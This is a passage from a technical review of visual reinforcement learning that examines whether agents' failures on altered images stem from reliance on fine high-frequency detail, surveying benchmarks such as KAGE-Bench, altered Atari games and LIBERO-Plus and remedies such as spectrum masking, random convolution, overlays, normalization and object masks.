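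Cherepanov and colleagues repeatedly tested each agent during training on both versions of the game, with 128 attempts per test, and kept its best result on each version. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60, 80 and 90 per cent of attempts on its training version in three successive tests, and in 10, 50 and 20 per cent on the altered version. Its scores are 0.90 and 0.50, although they come from different tests and the finished agent succeeds in only 20 per cent of attempts on the altered version. They chose this rule to find out whether an agent could in principle avoid a failure, because success on altered images often rises and falls during training. Since the scores are best results, someone who used the finished agent might well see larger drops.

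Averaged over each group, success fell from 0.90 to 0.42 for backgrounds, from 0.83 to 0.11 for filters, from 0.82 to 0.16 for lighting and from 0.86 to 0.32 for the single pair with recoloured platforms. It fell less for distracting objects (from 0.81 to 0.56) and changes to the character (from 0.76 to 0.60).

Success in training is sometimes below 1 partly because some agents never learned the game. Several pairs have a training success of 0.90 with a standard error of 0.10, which is what ten runs would give if nine always succeeded and one always failed. The percentage loss of success, which divides the drop by the success in training, is therefore better for comparing pairs.

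### The same failures sorted by frequency

Cherepanov and colleagues didn't design the benchmark around spatial frequency, but some of its pairs change mainly colour and broad areas while others change mainly fine detail:

| Change | Success before | Success after | Loss of success | Loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain black background to plain purple | 0.90 | 0.07 | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Hue of the whole picture shifted by 180 degrees | 0.86 | 0.01 | 98.8% | 23.5% |
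| All colour removed | 1.00 | 0.02 | 98.0% | 12.6% |
| Brightness at its highest setting | 0.90 | 0.04 | 95.6% | 20.3% |
| Cyan platforms to red | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% | 4.0% |
| Plain black background to random noise | 0.90 | 0.01 | 98.9% | 72.8% |
| Strong pixel noise over the whole picture | 0.90 | 0.13 | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| Pixelation in blocks of 3 pixels | 0.67 | 0.44 | 34.3% | 6.6% |

Many of the worst failures involve changes to colour and to large areas of the image. A plain purple background reduced the agents' success by 92 per cent, even though it has no fine texture. A background of random noise, which is mostly high-frequency, reduced it slightly more. But adding noise to a black background also makes it much brighter on average, so the fine pattern may have contributed little to the drop.

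The success measure exaggerates some failures. A character must cover 490 units in a run of about 500, so it fails if it loses more than around ten steps. With all colour removed, the agents still covered 87 per cent of their usual distance but almost never succeeded. Loss of distance better distinguishes small delays from severe failures. By this measure, the background changes were by far the worst, while pixel noise and pixelation were among the mildest changes in the table.

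A policy that ignores the image and makes the character move right and jump at every step succeeds 59 per cent of the time, so a success rate of 50 per cent on an altered version does not prove that an agent can still read the screen. Agents that succeeded 1 per cent of the time after a hue shift did worse on this measure than that policy. The policy's return is about −5,000, because it loses 10 points for each of its 500 jumps, so it has not learned the task in any useful sense.

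A change of colour can also affect edges. When the background changes from black to purple, a cyan platform gains an edge in the red channel, because purple contains red but cyan and black do not. A hue shift leaves every outline in place but moves it into different colour channels, where the encoder's kernels may not respond to it. An agent that relied on sharp edges of a particular colour could fail both tests. The colour results show that an agent can fail even when the image's detail is no finer or coarser than before, but they do not rule out that the agent used fine detail.

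Pixelation is the closest change in the benchmark to a low-pass filter, and it did the least harm of the eight. It is not a clean test, because it adds sharp edges as well as removing fine detail. The program keeps one pixel in every three along each direction, then repeats those pixels to restore the picture's size. A smooth slope of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 might become 10, 10, 10, 40, 40, 40, which replaces the small steps with a jump of 30. An object one pixel wide either disappears or becomes three pixels wide, depending on where it falls. The low loss suggests that these agents could do without the finest detail much of the time, but a smooth blur would give a result that is easier to interpret. The game has a blur setting, but none of the 34 pairs uses it.

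The noise filter is also a crude test. The noise had a standard deviation of 100 on the 255-point scale, enough to obscure much of the scene, and Cherepanov and colleagues did not test whether people could still play. The noise is equally strong at all frequencies, but most of its energy is high-frequency because an image has far more high-frequency components than low-frequency ones. Even so, it reduced the agents' success less than a hue shift, which adds no noise.

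### Backgrounds seen in training

Success on the new background averaged 0.42 across the ten background pairs, but it varied with the training background. It was 0.07 or lower in all five pairs that used a plain black background in training, and at least 0.65 in the five that used several colours or photographs.

Agents trained on black backgrounds lost 98.9 per cent of their success when tested on purple, lime and indigo ones. Agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost 18.8 per cent on the same test colours, although they had never seen those colours either. Agents trained with one photograph as the background lost 9.6 per cent when tested with a different one, and those trained with three photographs lost nothing.

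Reliance on background texture does not explain these results well. A plain black background has no texture, so agents trained on it could not have learned to rely on any. They failed because nothing in training had required them to cope with a varying background. If the agents trained on a single photograph had relied on its texture, changing the photograph should have hurt their performance, but it hardly did. However, different photographs may have similar fine texture, and the benchmark has only a few such pairs.

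Distracting objects also lowered the agents' success for reasons unrelated to frequency. Seven moving shapes with the same form and colour as the character reduced success by 92.0 per cent, most likely because the agents lost track of which shape they were controlling. When the character was an animated skeleton, other skeletons at fixed places in the level reduced success by only 1.4 per cent, while skeletons that followed the camera and so stayed in view reduced it by 31.4 per cent.

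Cherepanov and colleagues repeated the eight hardest pairs with agents trained on images overlaid with randomly coloured rectangles. These agents did better on seven of the eight pairs, but their success rate still fell by 97 per cent after the hue shift. On the recoloured platforms it fell by 96 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for agents trained without the rectangles. Agents trained on shifted or cropped images never learned the game, with a success rate of about 0.01 even on the training version.

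Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs after a trial with the same kind of agent, so that the set would include both severe and mild failures. They warn that other agents may fail in a different order, so the order of these failures is not a general ranking of visual changes. A game with bright flat colours may also encourage an agent to rely on colour more than a realistic scene would.

### Easier versions of Atari games

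An agent can also fail when the picture hardly changes. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered Atari games by editing the console's memory while the games ran. Some changes were visual, such as new colours for objects, but most changed the rules, usually to make the game easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Frostbite, they lined up the ice floes and held them still.

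Researchers tested six kinds of agent that learn from pixels, along with about 130 people, on one altered version of each of 15 games. People practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the altered version for 15 minutes each. They scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and noticeably lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. The agents did much worse in most of the altered games. Even IMPALA, the most robust of them, lost more than half of its score in 10 of the 15.

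The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The human players all played the original game first, so practice may explain part of their improvement. They could also keep learning during the altered game, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. But an agent that could cross between moving cars but failed when the cars stood still would plainly have learned something other than how to avoid cars.

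The clearest case is Pong, where the computer's paddle normally follows the ball up and down, so its height reveals the ball's height. Delfosse and colleagues describe earlier work in which agents learned to rely on the opponent's paddle to return the ball, even though maps of their sensitivity also highlighted the ball. In one altered version, the computer's paddle stops moving after it returns the ball. The paddle looks the same as in training, but its position is unusual. Moving an object changes the phases of its frequency components but not their amplitudes, so filtering out a frequency band would not have revealed this dependence. The dependence also complicates the blur tests in Pong, because an agent could win a few points by following the other paddle after the ball had vanished.

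The purely visual changes provide limited evidence about texture, because the PPO agents in this study received 84×84 greyscale images, in which a new colour appeared only as a lighter or darker area. Agents that worked from object positions or simplified masks instead of raw pixels hardly reacted to colour changes, but most of the rule changes still made them perform much worse. A better way of turning pixels into features would therefore remove some of these failures but leave many others.

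### Attributing a failure to frequency

A drop in score after an alteration shows that the agent's behaviour depends on something the alteration affected. Attributing the drop to a frequency band requires an alteration confined to that band, and median blur, contrast changes and pixelation all affect other bands too. Comparing bands also requires alterations of similar size by a stated measure, since a severe change to brightness will do more harm than a slight blur regardless of which band the agent relies on. The experimenter also needs to check that the task is still possible. A person could play the altered game, or another agent could, as one did in the blurred version of Bank Heist. Retraining on the altered images would also test this, and would show how much of the drop came from unfamiliarity, as it did for the classifiers that Jo and Bengio tested.

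By these standards, the low-frequency results are easier to interpret. The agents that failed against a plain purple background cannot have been responding to fine detail in it, because it had none. The adversarially trained agents that failed after a uniform change in brightness were responding to a change at zero frequency. A bias toward fine detail is therefore not necessary for the kind of fragility it is supposed to explain. It may still contribute to other failures, such as the ordinary agent's collapse under blur in Bank Heist and the effect of altered textures in the simulated houses, but both alterations changed more than one property of the images.

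None of these five studies removed one frequency band at a time from an agent's images, as Abello and colleagues did for classifiers. Such a test would take little extra work in KAGE-Bench, because its backgrounds are ordinary image files. An experimenter could combine the low frequencies of one background photograph with the high frequencies of another, as Lin and colleagues did with a classifier's training images, and show the result to an agent trained on the first photograph. The colours and broad layout would stay the same, and the character would remain visible. If the agent failed, the changed high frequencies would be the most likely cause. A second hybrid, with the original high frequencies and new low frequencies, would show whether the agent depended more on the low frequencies.

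## Remedies that change which frequencies an agent can use

If agents fail on altered images because they rely on fine detail, then reducing that reliance should make them fail less. Each remedy for visual fragility can therefore test this explanation. A remedy that works does not prove it, because altering the training images also makes them more varied, which protects against misleading colours and layouts as well as misleading textures. Comparing remedies that act on different frequencies, or that leave the balance of frequencies unchanged, is more informative.

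### The DeepMind Control generalization benchmark

Researchers have scored many of these remedies on the same test, which Hansen and Wang (2020) introduced in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*. An agent learns a simulated control task, such as making a figure walk or swinging up a pole on a cart, in one fixed setting. It then performs the task in four altered settings without further training. Two of these, easy and hard colours, recolour the background, the floor and the agent's body. The other two, easy and hard video, play videos behind the agent. Easy video draws on 10 videos and keeps the floor visible, while hard video draws on 100 and hides the floor too, according to *MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024).

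None of the four isolates a frequency band. New colours mainly change large areas, but they also change the contrast at every edge. A video changes colour, layout and texture together, and adds motion. Hard video may also remove useful information, since the floor can help show how the figure is moving.

### Masking a ring of the spectrum

The most direct attempt to change an agent's use of frequencies is Spectrum Random Masking, from Huang, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Spectrum Random Masking for Generalization in Image-based Reinforcement Learning*. It alters training images in three steps:

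1. Apply the Fourier transform to each colour channel and place zero frequency at the centre of the spectrum.
2. Choose a ring around the centre, with a random inner radius and a random width, and set every component inside it to zero.
3. Apply the inverse transform and train on the resulting picture, with the original action and reward.

The third step is safe only if the best action stays the same. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) call this assumption optimality invariance in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*. Flipping the picture of a cart and pole violates it, because the cart then has to move the other way. Deleting a ring leaves every object where it was. The agent receives three successive frames at a time, and all three lose the same ring, so the motion across them stays consistent.

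Huang and colleagues added the masking to DrQ, an agent that already trains on randomly shifted images. These are average scores over five tasks, each with a maximum of 1,000:

| Setting | DrQ | DrQ with masking |
|---|---|---|
| Easy colours | 876 | 935 |
| Hard colours | 603 | 833 |
| Easy video | 578 | 754 |
| Hard video | 139 | 227 |

Masking helped in all four settings. The largest gain, 230 points, came under hard colours, where much of the change is at low frequencies. The agent still mostly failed under hard video.

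The masking is also mild. Huang and colleagues measure radii as fractions of the spectrum's diagonal, and their rings are at most 0.05 wide, which is about 6 cycles in an image 84 pixels wide. If the program draws the inner radius evenly between 0 and 0.5 and the width evenly between 0 and 0.05, a ring covers a typical frequency about one time in twenty (0.025/0.5). Only half of the training batches get a ring, so a typical frequency is missing from roughly 2.5 per cent of all batches. The masking discourages dependence on any single narrow band, high or low, but the agent could still use fine detail.

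### Why removing only the high frequencies is not enough

Huang and colleagues also tried deleting the same ring of frequencies throughout training. Deleting a high band gave about the same early progress as no masking. Deleting a low band slowed early learning, but those agents eventually did better than the ones trained without a high band. A randomly placed ring beat every fixed ring in most settings.

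Deleting fine detail was not the best of the fixed masks, and moving the ring around helped, which suggests that fine detail was not the main cause of the failures. A plausible reason is that new backgrounds differ from the old one at many frequencies, so an agent restricted to low frequencies still depends on colours and broad areas that change. It also loses the sharp outlines that show where a thin pole or a small ball is.

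The test is weaker than the labels "high" and "low" suggest, because of the shape of the spectrum. On a scale where the diagonal is 1, purely horizontal and vertical frequencies end at about 0.35. The highest fixed ring ran from 0.4 to 0.5, so it lay entirely in the four corners and contained only about 9 per cent of the components, all of them fine diagonal patterns. Masking it would not have removed one-pixel vertical stripes. The lowest fixed ring began at 0.1, or about 12 cycles across an 84-pixel image, so masking it left the broadest areas intact. Neither mask is a true low-pass or high-pass filter, and training also included unmasked images. The experiment is evidence against deleting the finest patterns as a cure, but it did not test blur.

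Frequency masking is now one of many options. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists frequency-domain augmentation as an alternative that suits any task. *Learning to Manipulate Anywhere* (2024) included a frequency-based method in its augmentation scheme to help robots trained in simulation work in the real world. Its agents generalised poorly without augmentation, but that comparison removed the whole scheme, so the frequency-based method's contribution is unknown.

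### Random convolution

In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) put a convolutional layer with random weights between the picture and the agent. The layer's kernels are 3 pixels wide and get new random weights at every training iteration. One time in ten, the agent receives the clean picture instead. An extra penalty pushes the agent's features for the altered picture toward its features for the clean one. After training, the agent averages its decisions over ten randomly altered copies of each picture.

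The layer mixes red, green and blue in random proportions, so it repaints the scene. It also changes the balance of frequencies. One draw may resemble the low-pass kernel (½, ½) and the next the high-pass kernel (½, −½). For a row, a kernel with weights w_j multiplies a wave of frequency ω by

H(ω) = Σ w_j · e^(−iωj).

If the n weights are independent with mean zero and variance σ², the average of |H(ω)|² over many draws is nσ² at every frequency. Random convolution therefore has no bias toward any frequency band on average. Huang and colleagues say that it mainly changes low frequencies. This is compatible with the uniform average because most pictures have most of their energy at low frequencies, so the same proportional change moves pixel values further there.

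Random convolution can also help when the misleading cue has little to do with fine detail. Lee and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on pictures of bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. The misleading cue was overall brightness, which lies at or near zero frequency. Test accuracy was 40.3 per cent with ordinary training, 43.5 per cent with random changes of brightness, contrast and saturation, 70.9 per cent with greyscale conversion and 84.4 per cent with random convolution.

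The method also helped agents. After training on one level of CoinRun, a standard PPO agent succeeded 34.6 per cent of the time when only the style of the background changed. Random convolution with the feature penalty raised this to 78.1 per cent, while the best of the other augmentations reached 43.1 per cent. Each kernel changes colour and fine detail together, so the gain cannot be attributed to either change alone.

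### Overlaid photographs and unstable targets

Hansen and Wang introduced a different alteration, random overlay, which blends each training picture o with an unrelated photograph ε:

new picture = (1 − α) · o + α · ε, with α = 0.5.

The Fourier transform is linear, so each frequency component of the new picture is the average of the matching components of the old picture and the photograph. The overlay adds irrelevant content at all frequencies, mostly low ones, and halves the contrast of everything the agent needs to see.

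In their training method, SODA, the agent learns its task from rewards using only clean pictures. Separately, its encoder learns to predict the features of a clean picture from an altered copy. Under hard colours, SODA had similar average scores with random convolution (850) and overlay (826). Under easy video, it averaged 583 with convolution and 810 with overlay. Hansen and Wang suggest that convolution covers fewer kinds of variation, leaving out changes of texture and local colour. Convolution applies the same kernel to every part of the picture, while an overlaid photograph, like a video background, changes different places in different ways.

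How the altered pictures are used in training matters as much as what they contain. When Hansen and Wang trained a standard actor-critic agent directly on randomly convolved pictures, it averaged 277 under easy video. SODA used the same kind of alteration and scored more than twice as high, so the frequencies in the pictures can't explain the difference on their own.

Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, traced the instability to the targets of temporal-difference learning. In the earlier example, a reward of 1 and a next screen valued at 10 gave a target of 10.9. If random alterations make the agent value that screen at 6 one time and 14 another, the target jumps between 6.94 and 14.86. Their method, SVEA, computes the target from a clean picture and trains the estimate for the current state on both clean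 and altered copies. The actor learns only from clean pictures but uses the same encoder.

Huang and colleagues added their masking to SVEA as well:

| Method | Easy colours | Hard colours | Easy video | Hard video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA, convolution | 866 | 895 | 688 | 361 |
| SVEA, convolution and masking | 946 | 935 | 855 | 438 |
| SVEA, overlay | 929 | 889 | 848 | 468 |
| SVEA, overlay and masking | 942 | 911 | 896 | 581 |

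Masking still helps on average, so it contributes something the other alterations lack. But under hard video, SVEA with overlay and no masking scored more than twice as high as DrQ with masking (468 against 227). With convolution, masking lowered the hard-video score on two of the five tasks, in one case from 430 to 335.

*DeGuV* (2025) notes that strong augmentation makes training more complex and less data-efficient. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* combines several augmentations because relying on one can bias what the agent generalises to. The KAGE-Bench results are consistent with this, as training with coloured rectangles helped with most changes but hurt performance on recoloured platforms.

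### Changing averages and contrast inside the encoder

A remedy can also work without changing the balance between coarse and fine detail. In *Normalization Enhances Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2024) trained a driving agent in one kind of simulated weather and tested it in others. Adding two operations on the encoder's feature maps raised the share of training performance that DrQ-v2 kept from 14 to 97 per cent.

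During training, the first operation gives each feature map X the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the same map for another picture, Y:

X′ = σ_Y · (X − μ_X)/σ_X + μ_Y.

The row 110, 90, 110, 90 has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If the other map has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, the row becomes 70, 30, 70, 30. The constant falls from 100 to 50, and the amplitude of the alternation doubles, as would that of any other wave in the map. The second operation adjusts each map's mean and standard deviation by learned amounts, and it stays on after training.

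Neither operation changes the relative strength of the nonzero frequencies within a map. Both can still change the balance between maps, and some maps may respond to fine texture and others to broad areas, so the result does not rule out a role for fine detail. The result is easier to explain if the agent depended on brightness and contrast, which weather changes a great deal. SVEA did worse here than on the control benchmark. In one pair of conditions, SVEA with random convolution earned 53 and the agent with the added operations earned 173, although SVEA had done better in training.

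### Giving agents more fine detail

An experimenter can also add fine detail instead of removing it. If agents overfit to high frequencies, sharper pictures should give them more to overfit to. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* with the 16 games of Procgen, a collection with computer-generated levels that includes CoinRun. They rendered the same scenes at widths from 48 to 112 pixels without widening the field of view. The sharpest pictures could hold up to 56 cycles across their width, compared with 24 for the coarsest and 32 for the standard 64-pixel version.

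The effect depended on what came after the convolutional layers. The standard encoder, Impala, passes every value in every feature map to the next layer. At twice the basic width, that is 8 × 8 × 64 = 4,096 numbers for an image 64 pixels wide and 14 × 14 × 64 = 12,544 for one 112 pixels wide. A variant called Impoola averages each map first, so the next layer receives 64 numbers at either size. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Impoola* that this change improved generalisation at the standard resolution by 17 per cent with 35 per cent fewer weights.

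On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is optimal, Impoola's best score on new levels was 0.674, at 112 pixels, and Impala's was 0.527, at 80 pixels. Both the encoder and the resolution changed, so finer detail alone does not explain the 28 per cent difference. The gap between scores on training levels and new levels is more useful here. For the widest Impoola network, it shrank from about 0.30 at 48 pixels to 0.23 at 112, so overfitting decreased as fine detail increased.

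Impala's results seem to fit the high-frequency explanation better. The narrowest version of Impala performed worse on new levels as image resolution increased. But both encoders have the same convolutional layers, so convolution alone cannot explain the decline. Trumpp and colleagues also improved Impala at high resolution by shrinking the layer after the feature maps, or by adding a convolutional block that shrank the maps. On harder versions of the games, with longer training, both encoders did better with 96-pixel images than with 64-pixel ones.

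Averaging a feature map preserves information about whether fine detail is present in the picture but discards where it is. For example, the kernel (½, −½) turns the alternating row into +10, −10, +10, −10. A ReLU unit changes that to 10, 0, 10, 0, which averages 5, while a plain row averages 0. The 2025 paper suggests that this lower sensitivity to position may explain much of the improvement, which was largest in games where the view does not follow the agent.

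Higher resolution helped most in games with small or distant objects, such as Dodgeball and Starpilot, where agents needed the fine detail to track small moving objects. CoinRun gained little, since its obstacles are already clear at 64 pixels. The study covers one learning algorithm and one family of games, and training at 112 pixels took about 2.7 times as long as at 64.

### Transformers and pretrained encoders

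Replacing convolution altogether seems an obvious way to test for a convolutional bias. Hansen, Su and Wang trained vision transformers with reinforcement learning and found them especially prone to overfitting. Transformers may depend less on high frequencies than convolutional classifiers do, but that did not prevent these agents from overfitting.

Pretraining has had more favourable results. In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) froze 15 existing encoders, pretrained on photographs or video, and trained policies on top to copy expert demonstrations of ten simulated robot tasks. They then changed the lighting and surface textures or added distracting objects. Six of the seven most robust encoders were transformers. Three pairs of encoders, each a transformer and a ResNet, differed only in architecture.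 The transformer did much better in two pairs and about as well in the third.

This is some evidence that convolutional encoders are more fragile, but not that frequency is the reason. It also comes from imitation learning, where no value estimate trains the encoder. The training images and how they were altered mattered too. Encoders designed for robot control did well in the original scenes but generalised worse than several trained on ordinary photographs; the best robot-control encoder ranked seventh.

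Burns and colleagues also asked whether shape bias on the cue-conflict test predicts robust control. It did among the ResNets, but hardly at all among the transformers. Only ten of the 15 encoders, counting both architectures, had a shape score, so the correlation for ResNets rests on very few networks. The stylised-training results also showed that a high shape bias can go with greater sensitivity to blur.

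For transformers, a better predictor was how well the network's attention picked out objects without being trained to. The score is the area where attention and object overlap, divided by the total area they cover. If attention covers 60 pixels, the object covers 50 and they share 40, the score is 40/70, or about 0.57. A real robot picking up a screwdriver succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts with a high-scoring encoder and in none with an encoder designed for control. The score measures where a network's attention falls, and an encoder could score well using either coarse or fine outlines.

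### Showing the agent only the objects

Object masks take that idea further by removing the background before the agent sees it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained Atari agents on several kinds of masked image. One kept the pixels inside a box around each object and blacked out the rest. Another, the binary mask, replaced each object with a plain white rectangle. Agents trained with masks matched or outperformed agents trained on ordinary images in the unaltered games, and were much more robust to colour changes.

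A white rectangle on a black background has no texture, but its sharp edges contain a lot of high-frequency energy. The masks worked by removing irrelevant content at every frequency and keeping the relevant edges. This supports the link between irrelevant features and failure, but not the claim that those features are mainly high-frequency.

Every agent won 21–0 in the original version of Pong. In a modified version where the opponent's paddle stopped moving after returning the ball, the average score fell to −4.4 with ordinary pictures as input, 11.3 with binary masks and 20.0 with masks that kept the objects' pixels. An agent that received only a list of object properties, such as position and size, scored −21. It had no image to process, so a frequency bias in its encoder cannot have caused the failure.

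Masks can also hide useful details, such as the river banks in River Raid. Agents with masks learned the river's usual course from experience instead. When Blüml and colleagues straightened the river, these agents scored between about 2,700 and 2,930, while an agent with ordinary pictures scored 6,689. As in the earlier tests of altered Atari games, agents with masks still did worse when the rules changed.

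Blüml and colleagues used an existing tool to locate the objects, whereas MaDi learns what to hide. A small network multiplies each pixel by a number between 0 and 1, and trains on the same error as the critic. Strong augmentation helps because it keeps changing irrelevant pixels while the correct value stays the same, so dimming those pixels reduces the error. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that methods of this kind often find the right regions in original images but have difficulty doing so in altered ones.

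### Large pretrained robot policies

The largest current robot policies start from networks pretrained on huge collections of images and text, and then learn mostly from demonstrations. If fragility came mainly from small convolutional encoders and poor reward signals, these policies should have escaped it. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten of them on simulated household tasks with one kind of change at a time. The table gives success rates for four policies and the average for all ten:

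| Policy | Unaltered | New background textures | New lighting | Noise, blur and similar | New camera view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 92.4% | 85.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 78.5% | 79.6% | 79.4% | 15.8% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 80.0% | 59.1% | 25.3% | 4.3% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 25.3% | 4.4% | 19.3% | 1.1% |
| Average of ten | 90.6% | 67.5% | 61.0% | 50.8% | 28.5% |

Of the four changes, new background textures did the least harm on average, and moving the camera did by far the most, although this leaves the scene's materials and colours unchanged. Fei and colleagues found that several policies still succeeded when objects were added but failed when the target object was moved, which suggests that they had memorised positions. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped a great deal. Without it, a version of OpenVLA-OFT succeeded only 16.8 per cent of the time under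 new camera views.

Fine detail may still matter for some of these policies. UniVLA lost 15 points with new background textures but 70 with noise, blur and similar distortions. Noise adds high frequencies and blur removes them, so the result does not show which kind of change caused the loss. *CLAP* (2026) ran real-robot tests that included a patterned tablecloth, altered lighting and unfamiliar objects. UniVLA succeeded 16.7 per cent of the time and the paper's own policy 70.0 per cent. The paper suggests that UniVLA encodes irrelevant visual detail because its training requires it to reconstruct images.

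More recent policies have not solved the problem. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested seven policies under changes to vision, language and action, and their success rates fell from 79–97 per cent to 40–63 per cent. Hiding part of the scene reduced success the most, to an average of 33 per cent of its ordinary level, while distracting objects reduced it to 78 per cent. *Colosseum V2* (2026) is a finer test because it changes colour and texture separately for objects, tables and backgrounds. A new texture can still differ from the old one in both coarse pattern and fine grain, so this benchmark would need filtered textures to isolate a frequency band.
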